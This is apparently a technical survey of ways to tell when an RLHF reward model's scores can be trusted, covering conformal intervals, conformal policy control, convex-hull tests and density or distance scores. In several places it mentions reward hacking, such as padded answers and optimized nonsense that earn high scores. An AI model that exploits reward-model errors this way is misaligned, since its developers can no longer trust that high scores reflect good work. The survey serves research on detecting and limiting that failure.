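Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use conformal intervals to decide how much a policy should learn from each score. Their reward model predicts a set of quantiles for each response's rating and uses the median as the score. The quantiles divide the predicted range of ratings into slices of equal probability. For each held-out response, they take the narrowest block of k adjacent slices and increase k until the block contains the actual rating. They then apply the conformal rule to these values of k to get a single k for all new responses. The interval for a new response is its narrowest block of k slices, so it is wide where the model predicts a wide spread of ratings.

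The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It draws several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage, its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The policy then shifts toward responses with positive advantages. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a brief tip. A padded answer scores 20, a good answer scores 8, and the group average is 9, so the padded answer gets an advantage of 1.66 and the good one gets −0.15.

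Pan and colleagues convert the width of each interval into a noise variance and multiply the advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the signal variance is the part of the group's variance that noise doesn't explain. If the signal variance is 4, an answer with a noise variance of 36 keeps a tenth of its advantage, while one with a noise variance of 1 keeps four-fifths. This limits the damage from the padded answer if its interval is wide. It doesn't rescue the good answer, because the formula still subtracts the ordinary average of 9, and the good answer's advantage stays negative.

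The paper proves two theorems about the intervals. Theorem 3.1 guarantees the usual coverage on average if the held-out cases and the new response are exchangeable. But the held-out cases come from the reward model's training distribution, while the new responses come from a policy that training keeps changing. Theorem 3.2 guarantees coverage for individual responses in the limit of unlimited calibration data. It avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and that ratings of any given response have a single peak. Even under these assumptions, the quantiles can be wrong on a set of responses whose probability under the data shrinks to zero. The worst-case theorems of Fluri and colleagues show that an optimizer can move the policy into such a set.

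Pan and colleagues expect intervals to widen on unfamiliar responses, but their method doesn't ensure this. The network extrapolates its quantiles as an ordinary reward model extrapolates its score. If raters agreed closely on everything they saw, the network could predict a narrow interval for a kind of response that nobody has rated.

The experiments test whether narrow intervals identify accurate scores. Pan and colleagues ranked test responses from three datasets by interval width, kept the most confident half and measured how much of the variance in ratings the scores explained:

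| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35.7% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 56.3% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.0% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

Interval width is therefore a useful signal of reliability on familiar data, though only slightly better than the best alternative. Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments they describe test the reward model offline, without training a policy. They leave performance in policy training to future work and acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the intervals less reliable. The reweighting may well help as a heuristic, but the conformal guarantee no longer applies once the policy has changed.

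Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, use conformal prediction earlier in the pipeline to weight preference pairs. They calibrate on 100 samples per dataset and weight each pair by whether its two answers fall in prediction sets with 50% or 80% coverage. Across three models, three datasets, and both PPO and DPO, this raised the average score from a GPT-4o judge by 0.31 to 1.62 points out of 100. The coverage applies to the answers and does not bound the error of the reward model or the trained policy.

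### Reweighting for a known shift

An optimizer changes which responses appear, but not how raters would judge a given response. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to restore the average guarantee when one knows w, the ratio of each input's new probability to its old one. They weight each calibration gap in proportion to its input's w, add an infinite gap weighted by the new input's w, and take the smallest value with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it.

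Because of the infinite gap, the method gives no useful interval for inputs that are too unusual. Suppose the weights of 99 calibration responses add up to 99, as they would on average. A new response that is five times as likely under the new policy as under the old one contributes 5/104 of the total weight, or 4.8%, and the interval is wider but still finite. If the response is more than 11 times as likely, the infinite gap has more than 10% of the total weight and the interval becomes infinite.

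Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on NASA measurements of airfoil noise, with a coverage target of 90% and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% when the researchers shifted the test inputs. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split because a few heavily weighted cases dominated the calculation.

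A common formula for the effective number of calibration cases is (Σw)²/Σw². For a large sample, this is about n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the trust-region bounds. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 49, so 99 ratings count as about two. Bounds that depend on the largest ratio can be much more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 on a small group of inputs and 0.99 elsewhere. Such a bound divides the size of the calibration set by 21, while the formula above divides it by only 1.2. The paper shows how to choose a limit on the ratio while keeping a valid guarantee.

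The methods above treat the new distribution as fixed in advance. But a model often learns from earlier measurements and then proposes new cases, so the new cases depend on the data. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), Clara Fannjiang and colleagues extended the weighted method in 2022 to one round of this loop, in the design of biological molecules. Later papers covered many rounds. These extensions still give valid intervals only for a policy already chosen. If a developer estimates the risk of twenty policies and deploys the most aggressive one that looks safe, the developer is more likely to pick one whose risk the calibration data happen to understate.

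### Choosing a policy and its guarantee together

Prinster and colleagues address this problem by making the choice of policy part of the calibration. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most some tolerance α, and an optimized policy π that may not be safe. The loss can be any measurable quantity between 0 and an upper bound B, such as 1 when an output breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The calibration data are outputs of π₀ with their measured losses.

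A single number β controls how far the deployed policy can move from the safe one. It gives each output a probability proportional to

min( π(y), β · π₀(y) ).

When β is very small, the result is the safe policy, and when β is large enough, it is the optimized one. For example, take a prompt with three possible responses, where only C breaks the rule. The safe policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and the optimized policy with 10%, 20% and 70%. Different values of β produce these policies:

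| Cap β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 32% | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 70 | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The capped probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1, so an output's final probability can exceed β times its safe probability. At β = 10, C is 25 times as likely as under the safe policy.

To estimate the loss at a given β, Prinster and colleagues weight each calibration output by the ratio of its capped probability to its safe probability. They then add an imaginary output with the largest possible ratio and the worst possible loss, which plays the same role as the infinite gap in weighted conformal prediction. In the example, a tolerance of 5% would allow a cap of about 1.6 if the developer knew the true loss. With 1,000 calibration outputs in the expected proportions, the estimate allows a cap of about 1.4. With 100, the imaginary output counts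 for more, and the cap falls to about 0.8.

The search for β starts at the safe end and stops the first time the estimated loss exceeds α. Earlier work on conformal risk control assumed that the loss always falls as the control setting becomes safer. A policy's loss may not always fall this way, and the estimate might drop below α again at some larger β by chance. Stopping at the first violation prevents the search from selecting that larger β.

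Theorem 4.6 bounds the average loss of the chosen policy by

α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

Here ε measures stability as an upper limit on the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.069. The cap helps keep the policy stable because multiplying β by some factor changes no output's probability by more than that factor. This property holds by construction, without any assumption about the unknown loss.

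Stability can still be poor when violations are rare. With 100 calibration outputs in the example, replacing the only C with a harmless response would double the chosen cap from 0.8 to 1.6. Computing the exact weights over many rounds also requires summing over all orderings of the past data. Prinster and colleagues approximate these weights by treating past outputs as draws from a mixture of the earlier policies, and they estimate the largest ratio from samples, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they ran.

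Long sequences have too many possible outputs to add up their capped probabilities, but rejection sampling avoids the sum. The system draws an output from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀(y)/π(y)); otherwise it draws again. At β = 1.4 in the example, it accepts about 31% of draws. It can also draw from the safe policy with a matching acceptance rule, which tends to take less computation when β is small. A developer can change the tolerance later without retraining the optimized policy.

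### Three experiments

The medical experiment tests a related method from the same paper, in which the control setting is a confidence threshold for a language model's claims instead of a cap on its policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and an automated check had marked each claim as true or false against a reference answer. The method keeps only claims above the threshold, and the loss is the fraction of those that are false. Averaged over 25 random splits, the loss stayed at or below its target for all 20 tolerances, which ranged from 0.5% to 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

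The other two experiments cap a policy. In one, a model chose which records to learn from in three datasets on robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records and added ten, preferring those it was most uncertain about, which were also the most likely to break an artificial constraint. With a tolerance of 20%, policy control kept violations at the target while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unconstrained policy.

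In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 tokens in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Some sequences were defined as infeasible, to represent molecules a cell could not produce. Over 20 rounds of DPO without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Policy control held it near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control at all, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But those tolerances are loose, so the improvement is weak evidence about settings where even 1% infeasible sequences would be too much.

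### What reward-model error would require

None of the losses in these experiments is the error of a learned reward. No published work appears to apply conformal policy control to that problem, but the theorem would allow it. With scores and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 10, the loss could be defined as the amount by which a score exceeds the true reward, or 0 if it doesn't. The policy's average true reward would then be at least its average score minus the bound on its average loss.

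The developer would first need raters to judge responses sampled from the safe policy. The original preference data would work only if its responses came from the safe policy and its comparisons could be converted into ratings with a fixed zero. Noise in individual ratings would make the measured overestimates larger on average, which would loosen the bound but not invalidate it. The method would not detect a bias that all raters share.

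The safe policy must also meet the tolerance itself. If the reward model overrates the safe policy's responses by 0.6 on average, no amount of calibration can justify a tolerance of 0.5. Suppose instead that the average overestimate is 0.3 under both the safe policy and the capped policy, and that some response is 100 times as likely under the capped one. The imaginary worst case then has a weight of 100 and a loss of 10, and the estimate meets the 0.5 tolerance only with at least 4,750 rated responses.

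The developer must be able to compute the probability of a whole response under both policies, which is realistic with the weights of both models. The policies must also have overlapping support, which common sampling settings can break by dropping unlikely tokens. Formal overlap doesn't help much when a response is extremely rare under the safe policy, because the calibration sample will probably contain nothing like it and a low cap will keep it rare.

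Even if all this succeeded, the guarantee would concern average loss. A response that the reward model overrates by the full 10 points adds only 0.01 to the average if it appears once in a thousand outputs. The cap limits how common such a response can become, as it would in a quantilizer, but 0.01 is well within a tolerance of 0.5. The theorem also averages over prompts and calibration sets. Prinster and colleagues contrast this with Seldonian algorithms, which use more conservative bounds to ensure that the chosen policy meets its constraint with high probability. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the distribution of prompts stays the same after deployment.

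### Adjusting the interval as errors occur

Another repair works without probability ratios or a fixed distribution of prompts. After each prediction, the system checks the true outcome, then widens its interval if the outcome fell outside it and narrows it slightly otherwise. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the miss rate over any W consecutive steps exceeds α by at most (B + η)/(ηW), where B is the largest possible error and η is the size of the adjustments. If η is a tenth of B, the excess is at most one percentage point after 1,100 steps, even if an adversary chooses the data. This bound applies to the long-run average and doesn't guarantee anything about the next prediction.

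Huang and colleagues used such an interval to control a simulated car on a highway. A predictor forecast the distance to other vehicles, and the car switched to a cautious driving policy when the forecast and its interval indicated danger. They trained the system at speeds of up to 30 meters per second and tested it at up to 40. Each run ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. The fast policy alone lasted 19.4 seconds on average, and the switching policy lasted 37.8 seconds, though at a much lower speed. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with the interval as an input lasted only 25.0 seconds. The car can measure the true distance a few steps after each forecast, but for a chatbot, raters would have to judge a steady stream of responses while the policy trained.

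## Measuring the convex hull of the data

Conformal guarantees need either the probability of each response under two policies or a steady supply of new ratings. Checking whether a response lies in the convex hull of the rated data needs neither. This is a plausible test of trust because a model interpolates between rated cases inside the hull and has to extrapolate outside it, and under one strong assumption the test can be proved valid. But in a space with many features, nearly every new case falls outside the hull, including cases the model handles well. The model can also get cases inside the hull badly wrong.

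### A test that never draws the hull

A point x is in the hull of the rated points x₁, …, xₙ if it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1.

Suppose three rated responses have the features (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The point (1, 1) is inside their convex hull, with weights ½, ¼ and ¼. The point (3, 3) is outside, because it would need a weight of ¾ on the second response and ¾ on the third, which add up to more than 1. A separating line also proves that (3, 3) is outside, since the two features of every rated response add up to at most 4, while those of (3, 3) add up to 6.

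Listing the faces of the hull is impractical with many features, because n points in k dimensions can produce on the order of n^(k/2) faces, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 points and 20 features. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, avoid listing faces by treating the weights on the data points as the unknowns of a linear program. The program has one equation for each feature and one that makes the weights add up to 1. It has nothing to maximize, so the solver only has to check whether a nonnegative solution exists, which takes seconds.

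The political scientists King and Zeng wanted to flag what-if questions that can't be answered from a given dataset. Their example has 5,814 country-years, with variables such as trade openness, infant mortality and form of government. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 falls inside the hull, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 falls outside because no autocracy in the data resembles Canada in other respects. When they changed every full democracy into an autocracy and vice versa, only 28.4% of the hypothetical cases were inside the hull.

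King and Zeng also proved that conclusions can depend more on the choice of model farther from the data. If two models agree at the center of the data, and their slopes are at most L₁ and L₂, then at a distance D from the center they can disagree by at most (L₁ + L₂)D. This bound doesn't involve the hull. King and Zeng warn that a point can lie in an empty region in the middle of the hull, and they recommend measuring its distance from the data as well as checking whether it is in the hull.

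### When the hull does certify

The best case for the hull comes from research on safety constraints. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider drivers with different destinations and styles who all obey the same unknown rules. Each rule caps the total of some cost over a trip, and the cost is linear in known features of the driving. The method computes each driver's expected total for each feature and takes the convex hull of these totals.

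Any policy whose totals lie in the hull obeys every rule. By linearity, its cost is a weighted average of the drivers' costs, each of which is within the limit. If three drivers have costs of 3, 5 and 6 under some rule, a policy in their hull costs at most 6, so it is safe even though the limit is unknown. The hull is also the largest region we can show to be safe from the demonstrations, because for any policy outside it, some set of rules would forbid that policy while permitting everything the drivers did.

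The error bound mentioned earlier, for a score and a true reward that are both linear in the features, relies on the same averaging. To bound only overestimates, it is enough for the score to be linear and for the true reward of a blend to be at least the weighted average of its parts' true rewards. The model then overrates a blend by no more than it overrates the blend's most overrated part.

But raters often dislike blends. Suppose one answer to a programming question is in Python, another is in Java, and raters give both a 9. If a feature is 0 for Python and 1 for Java, an answer written half in each language is at 0.5, in the middle of the hull. A linear score gives this answer a 9 even though the program doesn't run.

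### New points are almost always outside

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that new data almost never fall inside the hull in more than about 100 dimensions. It cites a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As the paper states it, for large d, a new point is almost surely outside the hull if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely inside if N is above it. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ points.

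The first half of that statement is right, but 10¹³ points are far too few. For each data point, draw a small ball whose diameter runs from the center of the large ball to that point. Any z in the hull lies in at least one of the small balls. Otherwise every data point would fall short of z along the direction from the center to z, and a plane would separate z from the data. Each small ball has at most half the radius of the large one, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume. The hull of N points therefore fills at most N/2^d of the large ball, and for d = 100 an even chance of landing inside the hull requires at least 6 × 10²⁹ points. For points drawn uniformly from a cube, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid proved that the hull goes from filling almost none of the cube to almost all of it at around 2.136^d points, or about 10³³ for d = 100.

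Real features are not uniform, but a similar argument works for Gaussian ones. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, a typical new point is √d away from the center. It can be inside the hull only if at least one data point reaches that far in the same direction. Finding one such point takes about 1,300 draws for d = 10, 260,000 for d = 20, nearly 50 million for d = 30 and 10²³ for d = 100.

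Measurements on trained networks roughly follow this pattern. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 features that a pretrained image network computes, kept 10, 20 or 30 of them at random, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Dataset | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
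| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data. A curve that twists through 30 dimensions counts as 30-dimensional, even though a single number is enough to locate any point on it.

In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured how far test images lie outside the hull of the training images. Finding the weighted average of training images closest to each test image is a least-squares problem with the same constraints on the weights as before. On CIFAR-10, every test image was outside the hull. The farthest was about 3,500 units away. For comparison, the hull is 13,621 units across, and two training images are on average 4,838 units apart. The test images were also all outside the hull when images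 were represented by the 64 features that a trained network computes just before its final decision.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, then replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with its nearest point on the hull. A network's accuracy dropped from above 90% on the original images to 33% on the replacements. Using the hull as a certificate would therefore have meant rejecting all the original images and accepting all the replacements. Part of the drop occurred because the replacements are blurry mixtures that people would struggle to classify too. But a hull consists of such mixtures, and a mixture of many real cases often doesn't resemble any of them.

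### The hull depends on the coordinates

A nonlinear change of features can move a point into or out of the hull. Suppose one number t describes every case, and the training cases are t = 0 and t = 1. A new case at t = 0.5 is inside the hull. If a network instead represents each case as (t, t²), the training cases become (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their hull is the line segment between them. The new case becomes (0.5, 0.25), which is outside the hull.

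*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) raises this objection to Balestriero and colleagues. It used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstructs it, on small image classifiers. The autoencoder compressed the activities of the 128 units in the last hidden layer to between 2 and 16 numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. With eight or fewer, nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images in the compressed space, although this was not true in the layer itself. Yousefzadeh had seen no sign of such a space in the 64 features of a trained network, but had measured those features directly, without a nonlinear change of coordinates.

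When each image was represented by 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could test whether membership predicts accuracy. In a regression on both membership and distance to the nearest training image, distance accounted for most of the predictive power. Membership helped in some setups, but not reliably. Images far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified even inside the hull, and images just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly.

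### DOGE and SQOG

Two offline reinforcement learning methods build on the idea that a network can be trusted inside the hull. Both learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training uses the estimate for the next state as part of the target, so one overestimate can spread to many other estimates. Most offline methods therefore avoid actions missing from the data or lower their estimated values.

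Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) considered this too cautious in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*. In a simple task of moving along a line, they found that the errors of a learned Q tended to be small inside and near the hull of the data and larger far from it. Their method, DOGE, permits actions absent from the data if they are close enough to the recorded ones. It draws random actions in each recorded state and trains a second network, g, to predict how far each one is from the recorded action. The best prediction is the average distance to the actions recorded in that state. DOGE then maximizes Q while keeping the policy's average g below a threshold, normally the average of g over the dataset.

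Suppose half the actions recorded in a state are −1 and half are +1. Every action from −1 to 1 then has an average distance of 1 from them. For example, an action of 1 is 0 away from half of them and 2 away from the rest. The threshold is also 1, so the policy can use the whole interval, including the middle, where no actions were recorded. The permitted region can also be smaller than the hull. If eight of ten recorded actions are 0 and the others are −1 and 1, the threshold is 0.36, and a policy that always takes the same action has to stay within 0.2 of zero.

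Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, change the value function, Q, instead of the constraint on the policy. They define a trusted region as the convex hull of the recorded state-action pairs plus everything within a radius r of it. For an action in the data, Q's target is the usual one, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For an action inside the region but not in the data, the target is the current value of a nearby recorded action. In practice, their algorithm, SQOG, adds a little noise to a recorded action and trains the network to give the noisy action nearly the same value as the original. SQOG never computes the hull, and Yao and colleagues call exact computation of it "impractical and unnecessary".

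Both papers use D4RL, a collection of offline datasets in which a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. The scores below are averages over 12 datasets of simulated robots that run or hop, as Yao and colleagues report them:

| Method | Treatment of actions missing from the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | keeps the policy close to recorded actions | 58.2 |
| IQL | never evaluates them | 59.9 |
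| CQL | pushes their values down | 61.8 |
| DOGE | permits them if g is low on average | 64.1 |
| MCQ | sets their values with a generative model of the data | 68.4 |
| SQOG | gives them the values of nearby recorded actions | 70.7 |

SQOG had the highest score on eight of the 12 datasets and ran about 20 times faster than MCQ. On six maze datasets, DOGE scored 403 in total against 389 for IQL, a difference within the spread between runs. Removing the data from two small areas on the way to the goal was a more informative test. TD3+BC, CQL and IQL did much worse afterward, while DOGE remained competitive.

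These scores are true rewards from the simulator, so the policies did improve. But a small change in the push on a robot's joint usually changes the effect only slightly, and a method that fills gaps smoothly should do well wherever that is true. The scores therefore don't show that the hull is the right boundary, especially as neither algorithm checks whether a point is inside it.

### Bounded variation is not accuracy

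Li and colleagues support DOGE with a theorem about very wide networks. Let D be the distance from a point to the nearest data point, and m the smaller of the two points' lengths as vectors. The learned values at the two points differ by at most

C(√(mD) + 2D)

for some constant C. With C and m both equal to 1, the limit is 0.12 at a distance of 0.01 and 3 at a distance of 1. Inside the hull, D can't exceed the hull's diameter, and this is the hull's only role in the theorem. A point just outside the hull but next to a data point gets a much tighter limit than one in the middle of a large gap.

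Proposition 1 of Yao and colleagues extends this bound to their neighborhood of the hull, and Proposition 2 adds that Q is uniformly continuous there. Proposition 2 holds for any continuous function on any closed and bounded region, so it isn't specific to hulls. Both propositions compare learned values only with other learned values, so a network that outputs 5 for every input satisfies them but can be wrong everywhere.

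Proposition 3 is meant to relate the learned value to the true value. It assumes that Q is within ε/2 of the true value on the data. It then cites Proposition 2 for the claim that the true value of a missing action is within ε/2 of the true value of a nearby recorded one. But Proposition 2 is about the network, which is continuous by design, and the true value might not be continuous. For a robot near the edge of a platform, moving one more centimeter can make it fall. If the true value is smooth, the smoothness bound discussed earlier applies, and again the hull isn't needed.

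Yao and colleagues checked accuracy directly in a simulated double pendulum, where they could run the policy and measure its actual return. They looked at the two most common states in the data. In one of them, the best actions lay in a gap between recorded ones, and SQOG's values there were close to the measured returns, while TD3+BC's were not. The propositions can't provide this kind of evidence, but it covers only two states in a task with a one-dimensional action.

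### A hull over language-model responses

To use a hull on a reward model, a developer first has to turn each response into a list of numbers. The reward model's last hidden layer is the obvious choice because the score is linear in those features by construction, which satisfies half of the linearity assumption. But that layer often has thousands of features. With 4,096 independent Gaussian features, a typical new response would be 64 standard deviations from the center, while the most extreme of 200,000 rated responses would reach only about 4.5 in the same direction, so the test would reject essentially every new response.

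Using fewer features makes it easier for new responses to pass the test, but also makes the test easier to fool. If the only feature is the score itself, the hull is the range of scores that rated responses received. Zhang, Huo and colleagues optimized nonsense whose score rose from well below those of good reference answers to far above them, so such a test would presumably have accepted it during part of the search. A useful test would need features few enough for new responses to land inside the hull, yet detailed enough that the true reward is close to linear in them. Nobody can confirm that near-linearity from the ratings. The developer would also need to include the prompt in the features, or an answer that was good for one question would pass as an answer to another.

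When the ratings are comparisons, the hull should contain differences between responses rather than the responses themselves. In the earlier example of prose and lists, all four responses are rated and therefore lie in the hull of responses, but the ratings don't determine the offset between the two groups. Suppose both rewards are linear and the learned gap is within ε of the true gap for every rated pair. Then the learned gap is also within ε of the true gap for any two responses whose difference in features lies in the hull of the rated differences and their negatives. The difference between a list and a prose response lies outside this hull, because no rated pair compares the two formats. The condition on the rated pairs is demanding, since it limits the largest error instead of the average, and a single label per pair isn't enough to determine the size of the true gap. The ellipsoid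 penalty of Zhu and colleagues also uses differences, and it allows for noise in the ratings.

No published study appears to have sorted responses by hull membership and compared a reward model's accuracy inside and outside. The closest use of a hull is in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), which creates variants of rated responses by swapping words for synonyms, then trains on a variant at a corner of the hull of the variants' embeddings in place of the original. This helps choose training data but doesn't test whether a new response can be trusted. Dai and colleagues compared accuracy inside and outside a different region, defined by token probabilities. Their reward model was more accurate inside that region in all three training runs, although in one run the gap was only nine percentage points.

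## Density and distance scores as tests of resemblance to rated data

A density estimate is a function p(x), fitted to the rated data, that is high where those data are crowded and low where they are sparse. Unlike a convex hull, it can exclude the gaps between rated responses. It also carries more information than a support test such as the next-token cutoff of Dai and colleagues, which treats a common response and a one-in-a-million response alike. But a density ranking depends on the features used to describe the responses, and the reward model may score an unusual response correctly. The InfoRM method builds a related distance score into a reward model. This score is useful as a warning, but it doesn't bound the reward error.

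### From a density to a region

To get a region from a density, a developer picks a threshold λ and trusts the responses with p(x) > λ. A common choice of λ keeps 95% of the data, but many regions contain 95%. On a bell curve, for example, one could remove both tails, a single tail or a thin slice from the middle. Thresholding the density gives the region with the smallest volume.

Density also helps bound the error under the earlier smoothness assumption, that the reward error changes by at most K per unit of distance. Suppose there is a single feature, the average error over the data is ε, and the density is at least λ around some response. If the error at that response is t, smoothness implies errors nearby too, and together they add at least λt²/K to the average. So t can be at most √(εK/λ). With K = 2 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.2 where the density is 0.5, and 2 where it is 0.005.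 Knowing only that a response is within the support of the data gives no limit, because the density there can be arbitrarily close to zero. With many features the bound becomes very loose, because there is hardly any data near any one response.

### High likelihood for foreign data

Developers have to estimate the density, usually with a generative model, and such models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to data like their training set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300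 bits per image, and any threshold that accepted most CIFAR-10 images would also accept the house numbers. Two other types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 also gave house numbers higher likelihood. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood than new house numbers.

Even an exactly correct density can be higher at foreign points than at familiar ones if the foreign points are less spread out. Suppose the familiar data have 3,072 independent Gaussian features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical familiar point is then √3,072, or about 55, from the center. If the foreign data have the same center but half the standard deviation, a typical foreign point is about 28 from the center, where the familiar data's density is higher by a factor of about e¹¹⁵². *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, a 2021 paper, notes that the problem arises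 particularly when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data.

The center of a high-dimensional Gaussian has the highest density, yet almost no samples fall near it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes checking whether likelihoods are typical of the training data instead of whether they are high. This caught the foreign data in several of the difficult cases, but foreign data with typical likelihoods would still pass. The distinction also matters for text. Language models assign high likelihood to repetition, so a plain likelihood threshold would tend to accept a repetitive answer, which is a common result of overoptimization.

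### The same data in other coordinates

Suppose x is a response's length as a fraction of the maximum, and the rated responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density of x is 1 everywhere, so no length is unusual. Another developer might record x² instead, which has density 1/(2x) at a response of length x. A third might record √x, which has density 2√x at the same response.

| Length x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of √x |
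|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 16.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.97 |

If both developers keep the densest 95% of the data, the one who records x² rejects every response longer than 0.95, while the one who records √x rejects every response shorter than 0.05. All three descriptions contain the same information, and all three densities are exact.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, for nearly any positive, continuous score, some invertible transformation of the data turns that score into the density, and it needs to change only one coordinate. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, such as a standard Gaussian, a transformation can exchange the densities of any two points when the data has two or more features.

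A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. The coverage coefficients and divergences in the theorems on pessimism and trust regions use such ratios. But a ratio needs a second distribution, and choosing one means guessing how the anomalies are distributed, as Le Lan and Dinh point out. Text consists of discrete tokens, so it has probabilities instead of densities, but these too depend on arbitrary choices, such as how to split words into tokens.

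### Learning what is foreign from familiar data alone

The best boundary also depends on what the foreign data look like. Suppose familiar cases follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign cases follow the same curve centered on 2. A detector's AUROC is the probability that it rates a random foreign case as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Scoring cases by the true density of the familiar data, with lower density more suspicious, gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92. If the foreign cases are centered on −2 instead, the density score still gives 0.86, but the second rule drops to 0.08. A developer who has only familiar data can't tell which rule to use.

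Zhen Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm trained only on familiar examples can approach the performance of the best available detector on all kinds of foreign input. They proved that this is impossible in several settings. Even when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Token sequences of limited length meet this condition, but that doesn't help in practice because there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token responses. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, stress that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

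In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform definition of learning, in which, roughly, the amount of data needed may depend on the case at hand. The weaker definition is reasonable for foreign data that arrive by accident, but the stricter one fits reward models better because an optimizer produces its foreign responses after the developer has finished collecting data.

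### Distance in a network's features

Mahalanobis distance is a simpler alternative to a full density model. For a feature vector s and a group with mean μ and covariance Σ, it is

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ).

D has the same form as the ellipsoid penalty of Zhu and colleagues, but Σ describes the spread of a group of responses instead of the differences between rated pairs. For Gaussian features, a limit on D is equivalent to a density threshold. Linear changes of the features leave D unchanged, but nonlinear ones don't.

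A network's features may omit what distinguishes an unfamiliar input from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance, because training did not require features that separate dogs from cats. In larger networks, keeping only the directions in feature space most useful for detection raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one out-of-distribution dataset made detection worse on others.

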